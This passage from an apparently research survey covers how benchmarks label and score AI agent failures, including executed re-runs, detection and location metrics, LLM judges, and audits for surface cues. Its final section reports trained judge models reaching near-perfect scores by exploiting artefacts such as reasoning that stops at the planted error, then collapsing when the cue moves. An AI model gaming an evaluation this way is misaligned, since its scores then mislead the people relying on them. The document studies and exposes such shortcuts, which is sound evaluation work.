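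In and colleagues conclude that models did badly in earlier work largely because the benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models were incapable of the task. Their scores show that models and experts tend to suspect the same steps, but can't show that those steps caused the failures, because the experts also formed their opinions by reading the traces.

### Evidence from injected faults and re-runs

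Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that testers cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure by reading a finished trace. Researchers usually define a failure's cause by what would have happened without it, but many then have a model guess this from the trace. To support a causal claim, they argue, testers should restore the system to an intermediate point, change only the suspected cause, and run it again.

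Who&When Pro injects faults into runs, so the location of each fault is certain. *AgenTracer* regenerates the entire run, but Who&When Pro argues against this because the part before the error can then drift from the original. Injection can also leave shortcuts for a judge. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found one in an agent whose recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error. Nor does injection provide labels for the mistakes that agents make on their own.

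### Measuring the chance of success after each step

For natural failures, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart the agent from many points in its own failed run and count how often it succeeds. They define the prefix value as

V(h_t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with the steps it has left

Here h_t is the history up to step t: the task, the agent's actions and everything it saw in response. V(h_0) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run V is 0. The drop at step t is

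Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

The drops in a failed run add up to V(h_0), so dividing each drop by V(h_0) gives that step's share of the loss. A negative drop means the agent partly recovered.

With invented numbers, the curve for the revenue example could look like this:

| Step | What happens | V after the step | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.80 | – | – |
| 1–2 | The agent plans the work | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
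| 3 | The search returns the 2024 report | 0.56 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 4 | The memory stores the figure without a year | 0.08 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 5–6 | The agent prepares the answer | 0.08 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | The writer states the figure as 2025 revenue | 0 | 0.08 | 10% |
| 8 | The checker passes the answer | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The old report lowers the chance of success only somewhat at step 3, because the agent often notices the date and searches again. Most of the remaining chance disappears at step 4. Shen and colleagues treat the step with the largest drop as the decisive one, which here is step 4. They call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, as in this run, and erosion if the loss is more spread out.

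The point of no return is the first step after which the chance of success stays very low for the rest of the run. Shen and colleagues require 95% confidence that this chance is no higher than 15%, which in their procedure means that 24 continuations must all fail. After step 4, the agent still succeeds 8% of the time, so 24 continuations would probably include at least one success. After step 7, all 24 would fail, so step 7 is the point of no return.

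The checker receives no blame, even though a better one would have caught the mistake. V compares each action with what the same agent usually does, whereas the usual definition compares it with a correct action. If a checker approves everything, V doesn't drop at step 8, because the checker would have approved the answer on any other attempt. So the curve can't reveal a component that always fails in the same way, even though replacing it may be the best repair.

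*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead assigns blame by having the same agent redo a step and measuring how the outcomes change. Where steps interact, it uses Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every possible order of correcting the steps. For example, if correcting either step 3 or step 4 alone would have saved the run, each gets half the blame. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method has so far been validated only on two artificial models with known causes.

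To estimate V, Shen and colleagues start a fresh copy of the agent's computing environment and repeat the recorded commands. They mask details such as timestamps, compare each output with the original, and discard the run if anything else differs. They then give the agent its recorded messages, with nothing added, and let it continue with a new random seed. A continuation counts as a success if it passes the task's own tests.

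Testing every step thoroughly would take a lot of compute, so the researchers begin with eight continuations at every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, they test the steps in between to locate the drop more precisely. They then increase the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop.

### Judges' labels compared with the measurements

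Shen and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. Their first agent, which ran on Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. Failed runs on tasks the agent can hardly ever solve reveal little, because the chance of success is almost zero from the start. The researchers therefore took failures from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved between two and six times. They built curves for 47 failed runs, using about 331 continuations for each.

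Four OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, then read the traces and tried to identify the first mistake in each. Of their 188 answers, 26 reported no mistake. Only seven identified the decisive step, and 43 pointed to a step after the point of no return.

The researchers also measured the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the steps the judges had named. The chance did not fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. Most measurements used 16 continuations on each side of the step, enough to detect a drop of about 0.3, so some smaller drops may have gone unnoticed.

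In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, when it had just read the relevant code, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the problem lay elsewhere and searched for different code, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search was harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong idea. Three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated that idea in full, as the decisive step, and o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed. In 35 of the 47 failures, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, so a reader who looks for a visibly bad edit will usually place the start of the failure too late.

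The newer judges also flagged mistakes in successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in eight out of ten, compared with four for GPT-5.5 and three for o3. A successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later corrected, but the judges' prompt limited them to errors that lead to a wrong outcome or prevent a correct solution.

Agreement between judges was a poor indicator of whether they were right. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of 57 traces, which included successful runs, while the next closest pair agreed on 21. If a dataset is built by accepting a label whenever two closely related models agree, its labels may therefore reflect a tendency the models share rather than the correct answer.

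An annotator with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones without seeing the outcomes. The annotator flagged a mistake in only one successful run, but found none in seven of the failed ones. Of the 23 steps the annotator named, two lay within the largest drop and ten came after the point of no return. The researchers measured the chance of success around ten of the 23 steps, and it did not fall at five of them. In the Matplotlib run, the annotator chose step 20.

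Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same runs from the same pages. It flagged none of the successful runs, but the chance of success did not fall at nine of the twelve steps measured. A careful reader can evidently avoid false alarms and still miss the point where the agent went wrong. The study used only one human annotator, so it doesn't measure how much people's labels would differ.

### Whether single-answer scoring explains the poor results

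These measurements support part of the claim by In and colleagues. Of the 47 failures, 30 were erosions, in which no single step accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their procedure on the finished curves, it recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. A benchmark that accepts only one exact step would penalise even a method based on hundreds of re-runs.

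The judges still did poorly under a more forgiving rule, in which Shen and colleagues gave each answer credit for the share of the total loss that fell within one step of it. A judge could earn some credit by choosing any of several damaging steps. The two GPT-6 judges captured 16% of the loss on average and the human annotator 14%, compared with 4% for a random step. In the median run, the largest drop alone accounted for 39% of the loss. If the judges had been choosing different but equally good answers, they should have scored much higher.

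Single-answer scoring probably makes models look worse than they are, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because Shen and colleagues studied single coding agents and asked for the first mistake, while MP-Bench covers teams of agents and combines several attempts into a ranking. Measuring prefix values for some of MP-Bench's own traces would be a fairer test, and would also show whether the steps with three votes caused the failures.

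### How far to trust the re-runs

Shen and colleagues could replay only 70 of the 94 runs they tried (74%), because the others printed values that changed every time, such as random tokens. The curves leave out those other runs, and nobody knows whether failures in them follow the same pattern.

The step limit also affects the results. Each run had 100 steps, and a continuation received only those that were left. About 31% of continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers repeated part of the measurement on ten runs, giving each continuation the full 100 steps, the largest drop came later in four of them. A mistake can therefore look fatal partly because too few steps were left to recover from it.

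The study also covered 60 failed runs by a second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The judges picked the decisive step in only 14 of 240 answers, and at 63% of the labelled steps measured, the chance of success did not fall. The finding about judges held for both agents, though they belong to the same model family. The curves measured for one agent do not apply to another. A stronger research agent might regularly recover from the missing year at step 4, and its decisive step would then be a different one.

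Restoring a system accurately is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in runs where a tool failed at random. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tool failed in 5% of calls, and at 20 points when it failed in 20% of calls. The snapshots had not saved the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tool failed on different calls than in the original run. Saving that position removed the differences.

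This error should matter less for prefix values than for a single replay, since an average over many continuations needs the right odds, not the same sequence of events. The experiment also used no language model, and the task's final result never changed. But the experiment shows that testers should compare restored copies with the original run as well as with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the re-running methods they reviewed reported a measured rate of agreement. Shen and colleagues did check every replayed step against the record. Restarting from the beginning also gave a success rate consistent with the agent's usual one in the five runs where they tested this.

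### Failures that were still recoverable at the end

Naagarajan and Streif use a stricter test that doesn't depend on what a particular agent would do next. They studied τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. At each point in a failed run, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce that state. If they could before a step but not after it, that step made the goal unreachable. This can be confirmed from the database without relying on anyone's opinion.

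Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step that put the goal out of reach. The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In the other failures, the goal was still within reach when the agent gave up, often by passing the customer to a human. For these, the researchers followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end of the run. A rule that always picks the last step was right for 96% of the failures in one set of shop runs.

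That advantage disappears when the database confirms the label. Naagarajan and Streif tested three rules on 38 confirmed failures from a separate set of runs. One rule always named the first step, one the middle and one the last. The best rule scored 44.2%, against 42.5% for random guessing, which does so well because many of these runs have very few steps. The estimate is rough with only 38 cases, but it gives no sign that a step's position helps locate the failure.

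The share of failures with a confirmed step varies widely. It was 7.6% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified and 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. On the airline tasks, changing only the agent reduced the share from 35% to zero. The share also depends on how a lost run is defined. For the coding agent, the researchers counted a run as lost if applying the known fix no longer made the tests pass. If they had counted it as lost whenever the fix no longer fitted the changed code, the share would have been 52.4% instead of 7.6%.

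The revenue example has no irreversible step. Anyone could have searched again before the answer was sent, although in the invented curve this agent had only an 8% chance of success after step 4. The Matplotlib failure was probably similar. The agent could still have returned to the right code after a file search, but in 32 attempts it never produced a working fix.

### Which label suits which purpose

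The choice depends on what the benchmark's users will do with a diagnosis.

| Purpose | Most suitable label |
|---|---|
| Test many kinds of fault in every component | Location and type of an injected fault |
| Help developers decide what to inspect | Steps ranked by several experts, with their reasons |
| Decide when a particular agent should stop or start again | Prefix values, especially the point of no return |
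| Find actions that did irreversible damage | Check of the environment's state |

Expert labels cost more than injected faults, but they include the explanation needed to test diagnosis. A prefix-value curve can show that the agent's chance of success fell sharply at step 4, but someone still has to read the step to see that the agent's memory omitted the year.

Curves take 331 continuations per run, so few benchmarks could compute them for every natural failure. Measuring a sample would still be useful for checking how often the expert labels mark steps where the agent's chance of success fell. Each label should also come with the rule that produced it and, if it depends on re-runs, the exact agent and step limit. For failures where the agent gave up, "no decisive step" should be an acceptable answer, because otherwise the benchmark will reward systems for naming the last step.

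## Scoring detection, location and diagnosis

Once every scenario has a recorded correct answer, testers have to score a system's replies. Detection, location and diagnosis each need their own measures, and almost every common measure can give a high score to a system that would help little in practice.

### Hits, false alarms and how often runs fail

Suppose testers give a system 100 failed runs and 100 clean ones, and it flags 90 of the failed runs and 40 of the clean ones. Its hit rate, the share of failed runs it flags, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs it flags, is 40%. It classifies 150 of the 200 runs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%.

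Precision is the share of alarms that are right. In this test it is 90 out of 130, or 69%, but it is that high only because half the runs had failed. If 5% of 1,000 deployed runs failed, the same system would catch 45 of the 50 failures and raise false alarms on 380 of the 950 good runs. Its precision would fall to 45 out of 425, or 10.6%, and an engineer would have to open nine or ten flagged traces, on average, to find one real failure.

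If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of runs that fail, then

precision = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

With a 90% hit rate and 5% of runs failing, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 4.7% for most alarms to be correct. Accuracy also depends on the failure rate. On the deployed runs, this system is 61.5% accurate, while one that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate does not depend on the failure rate. It is 0.5 for this system (0.9 − 0.4) and 0 for any system that always or never raises an alarm.

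None of these figures reflects how serious each kind of error is. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which ranks models on deciding which patients to treat as possibly serious cases, gives 7 penalty points for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a harmless one. With those penalties, the example system gets 110 points on the 200 test runs, more than the 100 it would get by flagging every run. On the 1,000 deployed runs it gets 415, more than the 350 it would get by never flagging anything. The leaderboard sets its zero point at a similarly trivial policy, escalating every patient with the same heart-attack warning, so a model that does worse gets a negative score.

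Many systems give each run a suspicion score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area is convenient for comparing systems, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use.

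The example system only answers yes or no, which gives it an area of 0.75. A hypothetical selective system that ranks half of the failed runs above every clean run and scores the other half at random would also have an area of 0.75. If the engineers can accept false alarms on 5% of clean runs, the selective system catches 52.5% of failures. The example system can only meet that limit by discarding seven of every eight alarms at random, and then it catches 11%. The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate therefore distinguishes two systems that have the same area. However, measuring it requires many clean runs. With the 25 clean controls in AgentChaosBench, a 5% limit allows only one false alarm.

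### Margins of error

A hit rate of 90 out of 100 is an estimate, and another hundred failures would probably give a slightly different one. The 95% Wilson interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z = 1.96. The interval for 90 out of 100 runs from about 83% to 94%, and the interval for 40 out of 100 from about 31% to 50%. Putting the worst ends of both intervals into the precision formula gives a precision of 8% for the deployed system, and the best ends give 14%. This range is somewhat too wide, since both rates are unlikely to be at their worst together, but most alarms are false even at 14%.

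Papers often use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works poorly on small samples. If a system catches 25 failures out of 25, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several intervals on small test sets and recommends Wilson or Bayesian ones.

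### Naming the step or the component

For location, exact-step accuracy is the share of runs in which the system names the labelled step. Component accuracy is the share in which it names the labelled component, and is usually higher because one component can act many times. If the research agent had searched at steps 2, 3 and 5, a system that wrongly blamed step 5 would still have named the right component. With one method, Chen and colleagues found the exact step in 30.3% of runs and the right component in 65.9%.

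The two scores need not rise together, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. On the automatically generated agent teams in Who&When, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results with GPT-4o, an older model, when they supplied the task's correct answer:

| Method | Right component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% |
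| Reading the whole trace at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Reading one step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% |

Reading the whole trace gave the best component score but a step score worse than guessing. That method would be better for a manager deciding which team should investigate. A developer looking for the faulty instruction would do better with the other method, though neither is good. Component accuracy also becomes meaningless if a system may name several components and gets full marks if one of them is right, because it can then name every component.

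### Near misses

Sometimes a developer only needs to know roughly where to look, so testers can accept any answer within a few steps of the labelled one. On Who&When's longer runs, which come from Magentic-One, reading the trace one step at a time scored 14.7% with a tolerance of one step, and reading the whole trace at once scored 12.1%. With a tolerance of five steps, reading the whole trace scored higher, by 43.1% to 33.6%. Testers should set the tolerance before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards can let them decide which method wins.

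A tolerance also makes a guess more likely to count as correct. With a tolerance of two steps, a system that always names step 4 of an eight-step run is marked correct for five of the eight possible answers. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left the automatically generated runs, which have at most ten steps, out of their tolerance scores. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) includes those runs in its tolerance scores.

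Even on long traces, simple guessing can do about as well as an AI judge. *TRAIL* (2025) is a collection of 148 agent traces in which experts marked 841 errors. Naagarajan and Streif gave 143 of the traces, averaging about 32 steps, to a GPT-4o judge. It never named the exact step of the labelled error, but came within two steps in 18% of the traces. Random guessing would do so about 15% of the time in a 32-step trace, so the judge's near misses may be mostly luck. Always naming the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the information-retrieval traces and 3% of the coding ones.

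A near miss can also lead a developer to repair the wrong component. In the revenue example, step 4 comes right after step 3, but the developer would check the memory for one and the search tool for the other.

Some failures, such as walking in circles, span a range of steps. Testers usually score these by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of steps in both the predicted and the labelled range divided by the number in either. If the label is steps 3 to 4 and the system answers 3 to 7, the ranges share two of five steps, so the score is 0.4. The same error lowers the score more when the failure is short. A predicted range that starts and ends one step late scores 0 if the failure lasts one step and 0.91 if it lasts 21.

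### Matching the type and marking the explanation

The simplest measure of diagnosis is how often the system picks the labelled type of failure. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare because a random guess is right 25% of the time with four types and 7% with fifteen. Benchmarks that average over types often weight each by how common it is. In TRAIL, many types, including some serious ones, have very few examples, and a system could miss all of these with little effect on its weighted score.

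When a trace contains several errors, testers also have to choose a denominator for the score. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines TRAIL's "joint accuracy" as the share of reported errors that match a label in both place and type. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines it as the share of labelled errors that the system reports with the right place and type. Suppose a trace has five errors and a system reports only one of them, correctly. It scores 100% by the first definition and 20% by the second. If it instead reports 50 errors, including all five real ones, it scores 10% and 100%. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18% on TRAIL's information-retrieval traces and 5% on its coding traces, and a newer model's scores are comparable with those figures only if they use the same definition.

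A system can identify the right type of failure and still explain it wrongly. For example, the type "old data taken for current" could apply to the search tool, the memory or the writer. Benchmarks therefore often ask for a written explanation as well, which is harder to score.

Counting shared words takes little compute but is unreliable. If the correct explanation is "The search tool returned the 2024 report", the wrong answer "The writer misread the 2024 report" shares four words with it and gets a word-level F1 of 0.62. The right answer "An outdated filing came back from search" gets only 0.14.

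A better method is to split the explanation into single claims and check each one. In a medical prediction contest described in *scoring and evaluation*, a language model compares each claim with the data that the system received. This catches invented facts, but an explanation can be entirely true and still leave out the cause. For example, "The writer gave the figure as 2025 revenue and the checker passed it" contains no false claim but doesn't mention the old report. The marker should therefore check for claims that the trace does not support and for parts of the correct explanation that the answer leaves out.

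### From good detection to few correct analyses

A useful analysis needs all three parts to be right, and the losses multiply:

P(all correct) = P(detected) × P(located, if detected) × P(diagnosed, if detected and located)

If the example system finds the right step in half of the failures it flags and correctly explains half of those, it fully analyses 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5% of failures. For the 1,000 deployed runs, that is about 11 correct analyses among 425 alarms.

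Each later rate has to be measured only on runs that passed the earlier stages. Scores of 90% for detection, 50% for location and 50% for diagnosis on the same set of runs do not determine the combined result. It could be as high as 50% if the system detects, locates and diagnoses the same half of the failures, or zero if it locates one half and diagnoses the other. Testers should count the runs in which the system got all three right.

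Huang and colleagues did this for BenchTrace. Its 1,821 recorded runs come from six tasks: text adventures, household chores, grid navigation, science experiments, shopping and travel planning. Several models and agent designs produced the runs, and people sometimes helped agents that got stuck. The researchers kept only runs that added a new instance of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled every failure's steps, type and cause, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the most important failures. Another part of the benchmark tests whether agents avoid repeating failures they have seen.

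| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: accuracy | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Location: average overlap of each predicted range with the closest labelled one | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Location: average overlap of each labelled range with the closest predicted one | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Diagnosis: right type | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Diagnosis: explanation, marked from 0 to 1 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
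| All three correct | Under 30% | Under 30% |

The diagnosis scores are for models that had been given the correct steps. A run counted as fully correct only if its overlap was at least 0.6 and the judge accepted its explanation.

Every run in the set contains a failure, so always answering "there was a failure" would have scored 100% on detection, higher than either model. Without runs that contain no failure, it is also impossible to calculate a false-alarm rate. The detection question, whether the agent's performance had "room for improvement", was also very easy. In the text adventures, the prompt gave the agent's score next to the maximum, so a program could have answered by comparing the two numbers, without any understanding of the run.

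The travel planning results are more informative. Agents had completed 95% of the task on average before the researchers selected the runs, so their failures were less obvious. Detection accuracy fell to 60% for Qwen3-32B and 66% for GPT-4.1.

The combined figure of under 30% is harder to inflate, because always answering yes doesn't help a model locate or diagnose a failure. It may still be too pessimistic. Models given the text-adventure prompt had to say where better behaviour would most improve the result, which is not quite the same as where the failure lies, so a model could name a sensible step and lose the point. The cut-off of 0.6 is also fairly strict. For a failure at steps 10 to 19, an answer of 12 to 21 passes but 13 to 22 does not. Newer models would probably do better than these two, but it is unclear how much better.

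### Giving credit for "I don't know"

All the measures so far score a confident wrong answer the same as a hesitant one. The confident one is worse for a developer, who may spend a day working on the wrong component because of it. RadLE 2.0, a medical imaging test built by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, takes confidence into account. A model diagnoses 200 difficult radiology cases and rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

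Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, close to the radiologists' level, but did not have the highest combined score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. The lab found that several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less often.

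Accuracy alone had improved rapidly. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the first version of the test, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

The same scoring would work for failure analysis. Suppose one system names a step with full confidence in all 100 failed runs and is right in 30. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores 30 − 70 = −40. Another system answers in only 30 runs and is right in 20, so it scores 20 − 10 = +10. The second system has lower accuracy over all 100 runs, but a developer who follows its answers will usually look in the right place. Testers should report the share of runs answered alongside the score, because a system that never answers scores zero, which is also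 higher than −40.

A scoring rule based on stated confidence can discourage wild guesses without rewarding honest statements of doubt. Under one such rule, a system that states confidence c gains c points when it is right and loses c when it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score is c(2p − 1). When p is above one half, this score is positive and grows with c, so a system that is 60% sure does best by claiming to be certain.

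A squared penalty fixes this. The system gives a probability that its answer is right, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A system that is 60% sure has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it gives 60% and 0.40 if it gives 100%.

### When a language model does the marking

People can mark a few hundred explanations, but benchmarks with thousands usually use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes can bias the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If only 25% of a system's explanations are correct, this judge will accept 0.9 × 25% + 0.3 × 75% = 45% of them. It overstates the system's score when the true score is below 75% and understates it when the true score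 is higher.

The judge also makes systems look more alike. If a competing system's true score is 35%, the judge will score it at 51%, and a ten-point gap between the two systems will shrink to six points.

Testers can undo the distortion if they know the judge's error rates. With r for the share of explanations the judge accepts, a for the share of correct ones it accepts and w for the share of wrong ones it accepts, the corrected score is

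(r − w) / (a − w)

In the example, this gives (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.25, the true value. To estimate a and w, people mark a sample of the same explanations, preferably without seeing the judge's marks.

The human-marked sample has to be fairly large. With 200 explanations, half of them correct, Lee and colleagues' error formula puts the corrected figure of 25% between roughly 14% and 36%, however many explanations the judge has marked. Most of that uncertainty comes from w, so in this case people should spend more of their time marking wrong explanations. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the result to decide how to divide the rest.

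The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system, but they may not be. A stronger model's wrong explanations are likely to be more convincing, so the judge may accept more of them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers also affect judges, and proposes a method that allows their reliability to vary between groups of outputs. A simpler precaution is to have people mark some explanations from every system in the comparison.

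How well a judge should agree with people depends on how well people agree with one another. *RadMatch* (2026) compares radiology reports with reference reports finding by finding, and counts missed findings separately from unsupported ones. It tested eight judges. On serious errors in CT reports, seven of them had rank correlations with the experts between 0.40 and 0.48, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.40. Only the eighth, a small medical model, did badly, at 0.17. GPT-6 Astra did no better than the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B on one set of chest X-ray reports, and did not come first on any of the other sets. Breaking the job into small comparisons may have made the choice of judge matter less, and marking a diagnosis against a correct explanation is a similar job.

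*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that a judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other on 198 chatbot answers, each rated by three people. This does not necessarily make the judge the better marker. The difference probably arose because the study compared the judge with the average of the three ratings, in which individual quirks partly cancel, but compared the people with one another individually. A fair test would compare the judge with one person at a time.

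BenchTrace's marks for explanations need this kind of check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the explanations and had also helped write the reference explanations, so it may favour answers that resemble its own account of a failure. Huang and colleagues had a person check their measure of repeated failures but report no such check for the explanation marks. The marks do at least separate the two models, at 0.60 and 0.75, whereas word overlap scored them 0.34 and 0.33, putting the weaker model slightly ahead.

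## Checking that the benchmark cannot be passed on surface cues

If a tester builds 100 revenue cases and swaps in last year's report at step 3 every time, a program that always answers "step 3, search tool, old data" will get full marks without opening a trace. Most surface cues are harder to see than this one. The replacement report might lack a header that real search replies have, or the model that wrote the planted mistakes might use certain words unusually often. A system can then find the fault by picking out whatever looks unusual, and its score will be a poor guide to how well it handles failures that nobody planted.

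*Auditing Failure Attribution* proposes four tests for surface cues and applies them to three benchmarks: Who&When Pro, AFTraj (the dataset that came with *AgentForesight*) and Aegis, where the task is to name the agents at fault in a group conversation. The tests need no new labels. Many of the results are for GPT-4.1, an older model, but the flaws are in the data and could distort a newer model's score just as much.

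### Hiding most of the trace

Finding a mistake often requires comparing steps. In one Who&When Pro run, an agent in a household text game decides that a book is ready to put on the sofa, and only an earlier step shows that the agent never found the book. Input restriction tests whether a benchmark requires such comparisons. The tester gives a simple program only part of each trace, such as the step numbers or one step's text at a time, and measures how often the program still finds the labelled step.

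In the version that reads single steps, the program gives each step a score

s(x_t, t, T)

where x_t is the text of step t and T is the number of steps in the run. It then picks the step with the highest score. The program never compares what two steps say, so if it does well, a judge's high score is no evidence that the judge compared them either.

The household agent, ALFAgent, supplies 311 traces, each with 30 steps and one planted error. A word-counting classifier, trained on other tasks, picked the right step in all 311. GPT-4.1 did so in 58.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Without the agent's recorded reasoning, the classifier's accuracy fell to 21.2%. The classifier gave the most weight to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now" as signs of an error, perhaps because in many planted errors the agent claims progress it has not made. On smolagents, the only other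 part of Who&When Pro's text data that records reasoning at each step, the same method found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 traces.

Injecting the mistakes may have given the planted steps a recognisable style, or the mistakes may be plain enough for a careful reader to spot from one step. The study does not separate these explanations. In either case, a top score on these traces does not require comparing steps.

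ALFAgent has another cue. The steps after the planted error contain no recorded reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the right answer in 310 of the 311 traces.

Guessing from a step's position alone is also often right. Across all 6,257 text traces, a rule that names either the last or the second-last step, whichever works better for the agent system, is right 51.4% of the time. This is a much higher baseline than the random guessing that Jin and colleagues compared with GPT-5.6 Luna's scores, though they used a different selection of traces. On the video traces, always naming the last step scored 63.3%, averaged over two agent systems, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

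### Moving the cue

A cue in the data does not prove that a judge uses it. To find out, the tester moves the cue, leaves the error where it is and checks whether the judge's answer moves too. Let f(X) be the judge's answer for trace X, c(X) the step the cue points to, and X′ the altered trace. Among the traces where the judge first chose the cued step and the cue then moved, the follow rate is

F = the share for which f(X′) = c(X′)

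In ALFAgent, the researchers filled the empty reasoning fields after the error, so that the reasoning ran to step 30. When they filled them with one generic sentence, only 1 of 536 correct answers from the three judges moved to step 30. When they used reasoning that DeepSeek V4 Pro had written to fit the task, none of 361 answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved there. Rewording the faulty step also barely changed the accuracy of these two judges. The judges, which had no training on the benchmark, were evidently not relying on these cues.

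Training on the benchmark's labels produced very different judges. The researchers trained two small Qwen models twice each and tested them on unseen tasks.

| Judge | Original traces | Task-related reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 99.7% both times | 64.0% and 68.8% |
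| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

The trained judges lost 31 to 99 points. A developer choosing by the original scores could have picked the smallest model, which is almost useless when the reasoning continues after a mistake, as it would in an ordinary run. The larger trained model beat GPT-4.1 even after the change, but it could still use the wording cue.

The follow rate alone would not have shown this dependence. At most 8.4% of the trained judges' answers moved to step 30, and most of the correct answers they lost moved to other steps after the error. Testers should therefore report the change in accuracy along with the follow rate.

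### Scoring the cases where the cue fails

Residual accuracy is a judge's accuracy on the traces that the simple program gets wrong. It shows whether the judge can find errors that the cue does not reveal. It cannot be calculated against the word classifier on ALFAgent, because the classifier gets every trace right.

The number can flatter a judge if it stands alone. One of the two video systems has 168 traces. Always naming the last step misses 45 of the errors, and GPT-4.1 found 27 of those, a residual accuracy of 60%. But GPT-4.1 also missed 39 errors that the rule gets right. The difference in overall accuracy is always

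judge's accuracy − program's accuracy = gains − losses

with both gains and losses as shares of all traces. Here that is (27 − 39) / 168, so GPT-4.1 was 7.1 points behind a rule that never looks at the video.

GPT-4.1 scored 53.6% on the other video system mostly by naming the last step, which it did in 744 of 748 traces. It found only 2 of the 348 errors that occurred earlier.

### Changing the mix or the metric

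The last of the four tests rescores the same answers with a different mix of cases or a different metric. If the ranking changes, it depended on how the testers built the benchmark.

In AFTraj, a method reads a run one step at a time, and its first alarm should name the faulty step. Of the 163 failures in the official test, 108 are injected and 55 are natural.

| Method | Injected | Natural | All |
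|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees only the current step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
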